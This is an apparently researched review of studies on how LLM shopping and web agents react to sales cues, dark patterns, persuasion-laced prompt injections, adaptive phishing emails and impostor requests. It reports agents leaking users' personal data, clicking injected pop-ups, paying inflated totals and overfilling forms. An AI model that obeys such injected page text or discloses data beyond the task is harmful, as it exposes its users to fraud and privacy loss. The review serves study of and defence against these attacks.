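At equal prices, GPT-4o strongly favoured products with a scarcity claim, but it favoured products with a sentence about a serial number just as strongly. In both cases, it switched to the alternative when that was about 2% cheaper. The model probably favoured any description with an extra detail when nothing else separated the products. Without a neutral sentence for comparison, researchers could easily mistake this for an effect of scarcity.

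Length alone did not explain the effects of the two strongest cues. The bestseller claim was still worth 10.6% when the other product carried a neutral sentence of similar length. GPT-4o also distinguished between relevant and irrelevant endorsements, as an agent that treats endorsements as evidence should. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for one from audio experts.

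Such an agent could still overvalue them. Return to the shopper for whom the label raises one product's chance of being better from 50% to 55%, and suppose the better headphones are worth $20 more to the user. The label is then worth

(0.55 − 0.45) × $20 = $2

At the same odds, a $17 premium would make sense only if the better headphones were worth $170 more, which is more than either pair costs. A stronger belief in the label would justify a higher premium, but the experiment doesn't measure what the model believed or how well true bestseller labels predict quality. Buecheler and colleagues therefore warn that a price-equivalent alone doesn't show irrationality.

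The effect of these cues varied widely between models. The audio experts' recommendation was worth a 14.0% price difference to Llama 3.3 70B, but only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet and 1.5% to Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. Scarcity was worth no more than 2% to any model that engaged with the task. It made Claude Sonnet less likely to choose a product, and at equal prices the model chose the scarce one only 19% of the time. A high figure can also mean that a model gives little weight to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the bestseller at more than double the price, but even without any cue it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%.

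### The same fact in different words

False beliefs are a less likely explanation when both product descriptions give the same information. In one condition, Buecheler and colleagues described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the positively worded product 72% of the time. The positive wording had a price-equivalent of 22.3%, higher than that of the experts' endorsement.

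This is a framing effect that resembles a well-known human bias, but it doesn't appear with every wording or in every model. GPT-4o showed no preference between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10. The keep-or-return wording had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B or Jev, an effect of 1.6% on GPT-4o mini and one of 7.6% on Claude Sonnet.

The 22.3% premium also overstates how attractive the positive wording was. With these two sentences present, GPT-4o's choices were only about a tenth as sensitive to price as they were without any cues, so it could take a large premium to offset even a fairly modest preference. The preference may also be rational, because a reader might suspect that a seller who mentions returns has a problem with them. Telling the model that the researchers had assigned the two wordings at random would remove that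 reason.

### Defaults, suggestions and order

A preselected option normally tells a shopper little about the product, but the default was informative in an earlier study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025). The researchers had eight models play a game in which they chose between baskets of prizes worth different numbers of points. To see how many of a given prize a basket held, a model had to spend 2 points. In half of the games, the researchers offered a default basket.

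People ended up with the default basket 88% of the time when it was on offer, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini almost always did. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so it was usually a good choice, and accepting it more often than people did was not a mistake in this game. Those three models and GPT-4o mini earned 179.5 points on average, compared with 174.9 for people and 183.6 for optimal play. Without the default, GPT-4o mini earned only 143.

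Suggestions are better evidence of a weakness. At the start of some games, the researchers recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its highest number for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. GPT-4o's earnings fell from 171 points without a suggestion to less than 159 with one, while people's hardly changed. Some models also switched to a suggested basket that was worse than the one they had already chosen. The models may still have been following an instruction, since the message told the player to "consider" a particular basket. Cherep and colleagues suspect that training to please users plays a part. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

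Newer models also tend to keep defaults on a shopping site. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), agents using six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two groceries in each of six categories. They kept a preselected product in an estimated 92% of choices with little or no reasoning and 86% with extensive reasoning. When a label announced that a product had the highest customer satisfaction, the share of choices going to that product rose from 96% to 98% with more reasoning. Both changes are small, but they are in the direction one would expect from a more careful shopper, because the label contains information about the product and the preselection doesn't.

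*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version on Jev and two similar models, which kept the default 97.5% to 99.9% of the time. In the control group, the models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time, which Kaltenpoth and colleagues interpret as almost random choice. But each product was the target in half of the runs, so the rate would be near 50% even if the models had strong preferences. The control therefore can't show whether the models kept the default over a product they would otherwise have chosen. An agent could also keep the default because it regards a category as finished once something in it is selected, or because it assumes that the user made the selection.

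Order is usually even less informative than a default. In the ABxLab experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano had a clear bias toward the product it saw first. It was 88.8 percentage points more likely to choose that product, and ratings hardly affected its choices. For most models, order had a significant effect only when the ratings were equal, and it usually favored the product they saw last. The price method suggests that such a tiebreaker often costs the user little. GPT-4o's preference for the first product listed disappeared when that product cost 1% more, although GPT-4o mini's lasted until the premium reached 14%. A shop or marketplace can exploit this bias more easily than a seller can, because it decides the order.

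### What the user has asked for

A user's stated preference can largely determine whether a cue influences an agent. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the inserted lines lost nearly all their influence. When the user highly valued such recommendations, the agents almost always followed the line and largely ignored price and ratings. Other preferences had similar effects. When the user had a tight budget, for example, the agents chose mainly by price. A harmless remark about valuing experts could therefore make an agent much easier to deceive with a false endorsement.

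A cue can also lead an agent to neglect what the user requested. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models shopping requests with several requirements. One product met them all, and each alternative missed one, such as the preferred brand. The researchers then added a claim of high sales to one of the alternatives.

| Model | Correct without the claim | Correct with the claim |
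|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71.0% |

The agents gave popularity too much weight against an explicit request. Believing the sales claims does not fully excuse these errors, because even a product that really is popular can lack a requested feature. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without a cue varied from 72% to 94% across the paper's shopping comparisons. Messages about a flash sale or a last remaining item lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but changed the other three models' accuracy by at most 2.5. Some of these messages advertised 90% off, which would be a good reason to reconsider if true.

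The influence of these cues depends on how close the options are. In a hiring version of the test, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 98% or higher under every cue when the alternatives missed two of three criteria instead of one. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues also helped, cutting the drop in accuracy caused by the sales claim from 19.5 points to 8.5.

### Competing sellers and shorter searches

A seller gains less from a cue once its rivals copy it. In Chu and Hou's lists of ten skincare products, giving one invented brand the authority text cut the known brand's share of recommendations from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands had the text, the known brand's share recovered to 93.8%. The invented brands still needed the text, because as long as at least one of them had it, those without it received no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

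Sales cues can shorten an agent's visit to a site. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), discount and bestseller badges reduced the number of steps agents took. The agents tended to stop searching once they found a product they could justify choosing. A badge that provides this justification may win the seller a purchase but reduce the site's page views.

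## Deceptive web pages built to mislead people

Websites can trick people with false bestseller labels, paid extras added to the cart, questions worded so that "yes" means no, and hidden buttons for declining an offer. Agents will encounter these dark patterns even if nobody designs them for agents. In the largest experiment, dark patterns worked on agents about twice as often as on people, but an experiment on real websites found no clear difference. Agents mostly failed because they overlooked something, believed the page or reasoned badly, and none of these failures clearly requires a humanlike bias.

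### Six kinds of dark pattern

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for less than $30. Language models generated the websites for 600 of the tasks, and people checked that each task was possible and that its dark pattern worked as intended. The other 100 tasks used archived copies of real sites. An agent could always avoid the dark pattern and still finish the task.

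The researchers recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether the pattern worked. Both can happen at once, as when an agent buys the right flowers but also adds a vase the user didn't request.

When Cuvin and colleagues removed the deceptive patterns from the generated pages, all six agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks. With the patterns in place, they completed between 19.6% and 36.5%. The patterns worked in 59.6% of attempts by an agent using OpenAI's o3 and 78.5% of attempts by one using GPT-4o, with the other four agents in between. The 200 people recruited for the study, who did not know about the patterns, fell for them 31% of the time. On the archived sites, the patterns worked on agents 55.0% to 71.4% of the time and on people 33.4% of the time.

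The table shows how often each kind of pattern worked on the generated pages.

| Dark pattern | Example | Six agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A donation appears in the cart | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
| Urgency | A message warns that an item will soon be gone | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection | A question uses a double negative | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
| Social proof | A notice says how many people are viewing an item | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
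| Obstruction | A subscription is easy to start and hard to cancel | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Forced action | Creating an account looks compulsory | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |

People were nearly as vulnerable to sneaking as agents were, and the o3 agent did slightly better than people. The gap between people and agents was much wider for urgency and social proof, where the reader has to decide how much to trust a claim on the page.

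Some of the tasks probably exaggerate the influence of these claims. In one, an agent had to buy the best air fryer, and the two on offer both cost $882.90. One page added that the price had come down from $1,669.99, and the agent chose that fryer. As in the shopping experiments with identical products, even a weak hint can settle such a choice. Agents fell for no patterns on the control pages, but those pages contained none, so that result doesn't show how much the hint mattered. A more useful comparison would be how often agents bought the same fryer without the claim. Still, people faced the same tasks and followed such claims far less often, so ties between products can't explain the whole gap between agents and people.

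### Whether more capable models are easier to deceive

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and models that reason for longer are more vulnerable. Their main evidence comes from four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read screenshots. A model's size is its count of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so "3B" means three billion parameters.

| Size | Completed the task | Fell for the pattern | Did neither (minimum) |
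|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 11.7% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| 7B | 11.5% | 58.8% | 29.7% |
| 32B | 23.2% | 72.6% | 4.2% |
| 72B | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% |

(The paper's main text gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the smallest model, which makes little difference here.)

The last column follows from the other two. If no attempt by the 3B model had both outcomes, the share with neither was

100 − 11.7 − 43.8 = 44.5%

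Any overlap between the two outcomes would make that share larger. The smallest model reached neither outcome in almost half of its attempts or more, and an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy an unwanted extra there. Among attempts that reached either outcome, the pattern worked at least 43.8 / 55.5 = 79% of the time for the 3B model and at least 74% for the 72B model. Because these are minimums, they can't show that larger models are safer, but they don't suggest that vulnerability rises with size.

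The same problem appears with other weak models. The patterns worked on UI-TARS 1.5 7B and Nemotron Nano 12B only 23.3% of the time, less often than on people. But these models failed outright in 65% and 70% of attempts, respectively. Excluding those attempts, the patterns worked 67% and 78% of the time. The figure for GLM-4.5V, which failed outright in only 10% of attempts, was 72%.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrickyArena, a set of four test websites with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off. They tested six agents that all used GPT-4o but ran it with different software. A single dark pattern worked 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern. The agents that completed the most tasks also fell for the most patterns.

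The researchers then reviewed 50 attempts in which the weaker agents had failed the task and avoided the pattern. Some of these agents had avoided it deliberately, but most had stalled at a pop-up or given up before reaching the pattern.

But getting stuck doesn't explain all of the difference between the agents. Among the tasks each agent completed, the pattern worked on Skyvern 72% of the time and on Agent-E only 28%. Agent-E may have completed mainly the tasks in which the pattern was easier to avoid. All six agents completed the task while avoiding the pattern at similar rates, between 12.9% and 21.6%. The better agents completed more tasks, but the pattern worked on them in nearly all of the additional ones.

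The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Cuvin and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash use up to 256, 2,048 or 16,384 tokens for reasoning, and the patterns worked 38.5%, 57.7% and 71.2% of the time, respectively. With the smallest limit, the model neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern in at least 45% of attempts, so the first increase has the same explanation as the results for small models. That explanation doesn't fit the second increase, because the share of completed tasks fell from 38.5% to 26.9%. More reasoning made little difference for o3. The patterns worked 67.2% of the time at low effort and 70.2% at high effort, and task success hardly changed.

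One example suggests how longer reasoning could do harm by giving the model another chance to treat a deceptive message as evidence. Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that Air Fryer B would soon be gone forever. With 256 tokens for reasoning, the model dismissed this as "classic marketing", closed the pop-up and bought a different fryer. With about 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue that the product was worthwhile, and bought Air Fryer B. Such warnings usually exploit people's fear of missing out, but the model's written reasoning was about the product's quality.

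### People and agents on real websites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found much less difference between agents and people. The researchers wrote code that added dark patterns to 55 live websites while someone was using them, and created 313 tasks that exposed users to these patterns. Of the 29 people who took part, 25 thought the patterns were part of the sites. Overall, the patterns worked on people 32.5% of the time and on the five agents 31.7% to 37.6% of the time.

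The table shows how often each kind worked, which is 100% minus the avoidance rate that Guo and colleagues report.

| Dark pattern | Five agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 85–92% | 82% |
| Preselected option | 63–87% | 56% |
| Trick wording | 48–66% | 53% |
| Disguised advertisement | 16–55% | 40% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 0–35% | 14% |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 3–17% | 15% |
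| Apparently compulsory action | 8–17% | 8% |
| Fake social proof | 6–7% | 9% |
| More prominent button for the unwanted choice | 0–5% | 0% |

People and agents both fell for tricks that hid or obscured something and mostly resisted open pressure. No agent showed a statistically significant difference from people on any single kind of pattern, but many of these comparisons had around 30 attempts, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

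GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the generated patterns in DECEPTICON but only 31.7% in SusBench, so the tests must differ. The clearest difference is in how they use social proof. In the SusBench example, a line of social pressure accompanies a free trial that the user never requested, and the agent only has to click "No, thanks". In DECEPTICON, social proof can promote one of several products when the agent has to buy one, so the claim bears on the decision. An agent can easily refuse an irrelevant offer and still trust what a page says about the products it is comparing.

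The two tests also cover different tricks. SusBench has no separate categories for urgency and obstruction, which produced two of the widest gaps between agents and people in DECEPTICON. SusBench also excludes attempts in which the agent never responded to the pattern (between 6.4% and 12.8% of the total), so getting stuck did little to improve an agent's score.

Some of the results depend on what counts as falling for a trick. SusBench counts a hidden-information trick as successful if the agent never clicks a line such as "See extra fee of the product", but an agent told only to put an item in the cart might reasonably leave the fee for later. TrickyArena includes a cookie notice that makes accepting easy and refusing slow. If the user has said nothing about cookies, the user might have accepted them too. In SusBench, OpenAI's agent often paused to ask for confirmation, and an automated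 reply granted every request for permission, whereas a real user might have stopped the agent.

### What newer models get wrong

Better models resist some of these tricks but still fall for others. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) counted only attempts that reached the deceptive part of the page, which excluded agents that got stuck earlier. With a brief warning that websites may be untrustworthy, GPT-5.1 never clicked a pop-up that promised 90% off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked it 62% of the time, and every time when another model had tailored the pop-up to the user's request. All five models in the study always went on to pay when the site had added an item to the cart or raised the total 20% above the correct amount.

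*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6 Sol in nine simulated marketplaces. The sites listed no false prices or features, but steered shoppers in eight ways, including sponsored placement, late disclosure of costs and scarcity notices. Each task had one best product. Agents from five model families bought it 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% of the time with all eight methods.

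In this test, more capable models did better. In the general shop, with steering and little reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna never bought the best product, while the larger Terra did so 11.7% of the time and Sol, the largest, 51.7%. With more reasoning, Sol reached 90.0%. The apparent conflict with DECEPTICON reflects a difference in what the two studies measure, since a weak model that gets stuck has avoided the pattern in DECEPTICON but has failed to buy the best product in CAVEAT. Part of the improvement from Luna to Sol may therefore be general skill at shopping. General skill is less likely to explain the benefit of longer reasoning, because Sol already bought the best product every time with little reasoning when there was no steering.

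When each of the eight methods was used alone on Sol with little reasoning, what the site showed first mattered most. Sponsored placement lowered the rate of best purchases by 36.7 percentage points, a ranking that favoured other products by 25, and late disclosure of costs by 16.7. The other five methods lowered it by between 1.7 and 10 points each, including those that most resemble appeals to human biases, such as discount claims, preselected extras, and notices about scarcity and popularity.

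Controlling the order of search results can keep even a careful model from buying the best product if there are enough products. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best one in 90% of attempts without steering and in none of 50 attempts with it. In all 50 steered attempts, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

### Why agents fail

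Cuvin and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found three common types of failure: the agent overlooked the trick, believed it, or reasoned badly about it. They do not report how many failures were of each type, but other experiments help to distinguish the types.

#### Not noticing

An agent may leave a donation in the cart without mentioning it, and it could accept preselected options, hidden fees and altered totals the same way. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to check that the total was correct, it still missed every 20% increase, but it missed fewer increases of 50% or 100%.

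What an agent notices depends partly on the software that shows it the page. Guo and colleagues tested one version of Claude Sonnet 4 that saw only screenshots and another that also received the page's code. Pop-up advertisements worked on the screenshot-only version 34.5% of the time and on the version with code 6.9%, apparently because the code revealed close buttons that were hard to see. Disguised advertisements worked on the screenshot-only version 16.1% of the time and on the version with code 53.3%. The software for the version with code drew a box around each button and sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. Both versions used the same model, so a bias in the model can't easily explain why they failed on different tricks.

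An agent can also seem inattentive when it is following standing instructions. Four of the six main agents in DECEPTICON had instructions not to interact with useless elements such as logins and donations. Removing a donation from the cart would break that rule, so some of the agents that left one there may have been obeying their operator.

Agents can also fail to act on a clear warning. In one test, Cuvin and colleagues changed the web address in GLM-4.5V's instructions to one that openly described the website as evil and trying to trick its visitors. The patterns worked 65% of the time, compared with 66.7% with an ordinary address.

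#### Believing the page

The agent that chose the air fryer with the reduced price believed what the page said, and false beliefs could also explain many of the cases where urgency and social proof worked.

A page can also mislead an agent without making a false statement. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 140 office tasks. Each task had one version with a clear chart and another with a misleading chart from which the right answer could still be worked out. One misleading chart combined old and new wildfire records that were not comparable, which made the current risk look low. Average success fell from 77.4% with clear charts to 43.2% with misleading ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 83.6% to 51.4%.

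The misleading chart made models fail about half of the tasks they had solved with the clear one. In 89% of these failures, the model took the wrong action that the chart suggested. The models were therefore relying on the chart and misreading it, rather than becoming generally confused. People make such mistakes too, but misreading a chart doesn't require attachment to past effort, dislike of losses or a desire to follow the crowd.

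An agent that clicks a deceptive pop-up may be both believing its claim and obeying its instruction. GPT-4o clicked a pop-up offering 90% off in 53% of attempts. It clicked at the same rate when Shi and colleagues replaced the offer with a notice telling it to click to recover from an error, and in 62% of attempts when the notice was about a required update. All three messages told the agent to click. If the discount had appealed to a bias, it should have drawn more clicks than the error message.

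#### Faulty reasoning

Some agents notice a trick and still make the wrong choice. One question in DECEPTICON asked whether the user opposed not allowing the site to share personal information. The agent recognised the double negative as deceptive and correctly worked out that opposing "not allowing" meant allowing. It then decided to answer yes because it did not want to allow sharing. Trick wording also worked on about half of the people in SusBench, but difficulty with a double negative is a reading limitation rather than a preference that a designer can exploit in other ways.

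Several obstacles at once can also confuse an agent. In TrickyArena, the BrowserUse agent ignored a political advertisement asking for donations when it was the only dark pattern on a news site. After Ersoy and colleagues added three more patterns that opened windows over the page, the agent opened several of them without a clear plan and clicked the donation button behind them. The donation request was the same in both cases, so its appeal can't explain the difference.

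The failure closest to a bias appeared in the large CAVEAT shop. Li, Epperson and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products that were best on two features, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only which feature came first in the request. Among the products it had inspected, Sol bought the one that was best on the first feature in 45 of 50 attempts. When the order was reversed, it did the same for the new first feature in 41 of 50. The request gave both features equal weight, so the order should not have mattered. But people often mention what matters most first, and in its explanations Sol attributed such a priority to the user, so it may have drawn a reasonable but wrong inference. A website could not use this effect directly, because the user writes the request.

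### Testing for a bias directly

Preselection, social proof and urgency remain the best candidates for tactics that work on agents through a humanlike bias. But bias isn't the only possible explanation, since every agent that kept a preselected extra could have missed it, and every one that followed a popularity claim could have believed it.

A researcher could remove both explanations by telling the agent the truth. The operator's instructions would tell one group of agents that the countdown restarts for every visitor, the customer numbers are made up, and one of two equally priced options was ticked at random. The agents would have to repeat these facts before choosing, to show that they had noticed them. A second group would receive the same instructions and see the same products without the countdown, the numbers or the tick. If the first group still chose the promoted products more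 often, oversight and false belief could not explain the difference, and a bias would become a plausible explanation.

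## Getting an agent to disclose its user's data

An agent that books travel needs its user's name, address and payment details. One that handles email can read private messages and may have access to saved passwords. A website can ask for such data through form fields that the task doesn't require or through repeated consent requests. Someone writing to the agent can start with a small request and work up to asking for a password. In tests, agents mostly gave data away because they overlooked a consent box, tried to complete a form or believed a false story. There is little evidence that agreeing to a small request makes agents more willing to grant a large one, as it does in people.

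### Consent boxes, terms and pop-ups

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites that resembled popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. They tested six agents. Four combined a general-purpose model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with a program called Browser Use. The other two were commercial products, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. The agents received details of a fictional user, John Doe. Depending on the agent and the site, these included his name, email address, birthday, phone number, home address and password. Each agent could abandon a task if it got stuck or decided not to continue.

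All six agents passed the tests of popularity, scarcity and urgency claims by choosing a product without the claim. They may have passed by luck, since GPT-4o passed a similar test by taking the first item with a reasonable price. The agents did much worse on tests involving permission to share the user's data. All four Browser Use agents left a preselected consent box ticked and, in another test, subscribed to a content creator despite a notice that subscribing allowed the site to share personal information with its partners. Three of them gave the wrong answer to a confusingly worded consent question. In each of these three tests, the two commercial agents paused to ask the user what to do.

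Some of these failures did not clearly go against the user's wishes. The user had requested the subscription, and in the test with the data-sharing notice, the agent could pass only by giving up the subscription or asking first. Some of the people who later did the tasks were not concerned about the disclosure.

Tang and colleagues then categorized the reasons for failure in the agents' written reasoning. The most common, with 16 instances, was that the agent showed no awareness of the dark pattern. In five instances, the agent noticed the pattern but considered it irrelevant to the task. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek, for example, both noted the preselected consent box and left it checked. They may have treated it as an already completed part of the form.

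An agent gave in to repeated requests in only three instances. Of the 16 tactics, this is the closest to engagement-maximizing design, because it works by wearing the user down. On the test site, a pop-up kept asking for the user's location while the agent tried to change a setting. Only Claude Computer Use failed that test, so the three instances may come from very few attempts. An agent might also agree just to clear the pop-up. Comparing this site with one that asks once would show whether repetition made a difference.

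### People supervising an agent

In the second phase, 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. The table shows how often they avoided the patterns that involved personal data.

| What the site did | Working alone | Supervising |
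|---|---|---|
| Ticked a consent box in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Worded a consent question confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Stated that subscribing meant sharing data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Put a data-sharing clause deep in its terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Demanded an account before accepting a comment | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Kept asking for the user's location | 83.3% | 100% |

Of the 16 patterns, people did better as supervisors on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's text counts 14 improvements, while Tran's university news article, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, reports that supervisors fell for the patterns more often. Neither matches the published percentages. Each percentage represents only 10 to 12 people, so the apparent decline for compulsory accounts is the difference between 4 people out of 10 and 3 out of 12.

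Supervisors often skipped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms, and so avoided a pattern they hadn't identified. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that they were better at spotting tricks. Skipping a recording also takes less resolve than abandoning a task of one's own. Some of the improvement is due to Operator, which in the first phase had avoided all 16 patterns or paused to ask. When supervisors still failed, they may have approved something that Operator would have left for them to decide.

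Supervision also caused new problems. People supervising an agent reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two inspected only the browser tab it had opened. The screen showed the agent's plan beside its actions, and eight participants had to keep switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Asking a person to confirm before the agent sends data is therefore less useful if they can't see what the agent has checked.

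*The Obvious Invisible Threat* reports tests of six agents and 39 people on 234 malicious web pages, where the attacks included attempts to obtain private information. Both agents and people were susceptible to many of the attacks, so simple oversight may not reliably prevent disclosure.

### Forms that ask for too much

An agent can give a website more of its user's data than the site needs, even without being tricked. Many privacy laws include a principle of data minimization, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as collecting, using or sharing only the personal information that is necessary. Data minimization is harder with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent has to work out from a request in everyday language which data the task requires.

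*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 ordinary tasks in ten phone apps built for the experiment. The apps recorded everything the agents typed, even if they never submitted it. Some forms had an optional personal field, such as date of birth, between two required ones. Others asked for an optional insurance number or had a box asking for the user's phone number again for marketing. Sensitive data required the user's permission, but a simulated user always granted it, so only the agent's own restraint limited what it disclosed.

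| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and met the privacy standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% |

The privacy standard was a score of at least 0.7 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in 43% of the tasks it completed, and Gemini 3 Pro in 56%. The most persistent fault was filling in optional fields for personal information. Nobody had pressured the agents or offered them anything, so they appear to have filled in these fields because they were too thorough.

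A form can also lead an agent to data that the user never gave it for the task. Suppose a user wants to return a purchase and tells the agent the item, the date and the reason. The shop's form asks for one more detail, which appears only in the user's account. The agent is logged in, so it can open the order history and find the answer. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, call this an information gap. If L is the set of sources the user provided and H the more sensitive sources that the agent can also reach, then a requested field g creates a gap when

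g ∉ L and g ∈ H

While looking for g, the agent reads other private details, which stay in its context. The form then presents optional fields, with help text suggesting that more information would be useful, and the agent may fill them with these details. This can expose other people too, such as a job applicant's references or a traveller's companions.

Cheong and colleagues tested three agent programs and six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on job applications, returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The average rate of unauthorized disclosure was about 37%, and removing the information gap reduced disclosure by more than 50%. The researchers counted every optional field as unauthorized, so these figures include disclosures of very different seriousness. The pages made only visible requests related to the task and contained no hidden instructions. The agents disclosed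 data mostly because they were trying to finish the form, which does not require a humanlike bias.

### Persuasion measured in clicks

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the principles that persuade people also work on agents. The researchers combined each of seven principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini with five known ways of manipulating language models, such as telling them to ignore earlier instructions. They placed the resulting texts on copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a button or link that led to another site. The benchmark did not measure whether agents disclosed data, but an attacker who controls that site could then ask for it.

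The attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 attempts, or 25%, ranging from 13% with GPT-5 to 43% with DeepSeek-R1. Each principle featured in 18 tasks × 5 methods × 6 models = 540 attempts, which gives these success rates:

| Principle | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof (other people do it) | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency (it fits earlier behaviour) | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity (it returns a favour) | 134 | 25% |
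| Authority | 130 | 24% |
| Scarcity | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | 113 | 21% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 99 | 18% |

Every text in the experiment was a prompt injection that told the agent to click, and each also used a persuasion principle. Because there was no version without one, we can't tell whether persuasion added anything, even to the 32% for social proof.

The form of the request mattered more than the persuasion principle behind it. When Korgul and colleagues put the same 35 texts on an email site with either a button or a link, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button 66% of the time and the link 9%. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked the button 46% of the time and the link 6%. Mentioning the user's task also made requests more successful. On a calendar site, replacing a general phrase about viewing content with one about the event raised the success rate from 3.3% to 18.6%.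 An agent has more reason to click something that appears necessary for its task, whether or not the text appeals to a human weakness.

### Phishing emails

Phishing messages pose as legitimate ones to obtain passwords or other information. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested email agents using six models on old phishing messages from public collections, and all six models handled every message safely. They then had a language model write new messages and repeatedly revise its writing instructions based on how each agent responded. The new messages contained no fake system messages or commands to ignore instructions.

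Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5 often failed to recognise the revised messages and often complied with them. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 also missed many but complied less often, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained largely resistant. Tan and colleagues then produced a general set of writing instructions and tested it on nine other models. Four recognised fewer than 10% of the messages and complied with more than 45%.

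Compliance included clicking a link, providing information or drafting an unsafe reply, so the compliance rate covers more than disclosed data. The agents only chose actions and wrote drafts, and no message was sent outside the test. Recognition was also defined loosely, since an agent got credit for detecting a message it had archived without suspecting anything.

The researchers looked for Cialdini's principles in 180 of the messages. Agents were more likely to miss messages that used commitment, for example by presenting a request as the next step in shared work (a correlation of 0.24). They were less likely to miss messages that used urgency (−0.20) or authority (−0.15). Commitment's correlation with compliance was only 0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in compliance. The analysis pooled messages tailored to different agents. If the messages written for the weakest agents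 used commitment most, commitment would look effective even if it made no difference.

A follow-up that changed the instructions is more informative. Without the commitment framing, GPT-5.4 recognised 58% of the messages, up from 25%, and its compliance fell from 17% to zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash also recognised more of them, but its compliance stayed at 8%. When authority and urgency replaced commitment, both models recognised every message and complied with none. The percentages suggest batches of about a dozen messages, so GPT-5.4's fall in compliance may amount to two messages.

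### Long conversations with an impostor

In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could use a simulated bank account, a password manager and more than 30 apps. GPT-5.4 impersonated someone, such as a relative in trouble, and followed one of 320 plans, each with several requests. People wrote the plans with advice from fraud specialists, spending about an hour on each. An attack succeeded if the agent transferred money without authorization or leaked login details.

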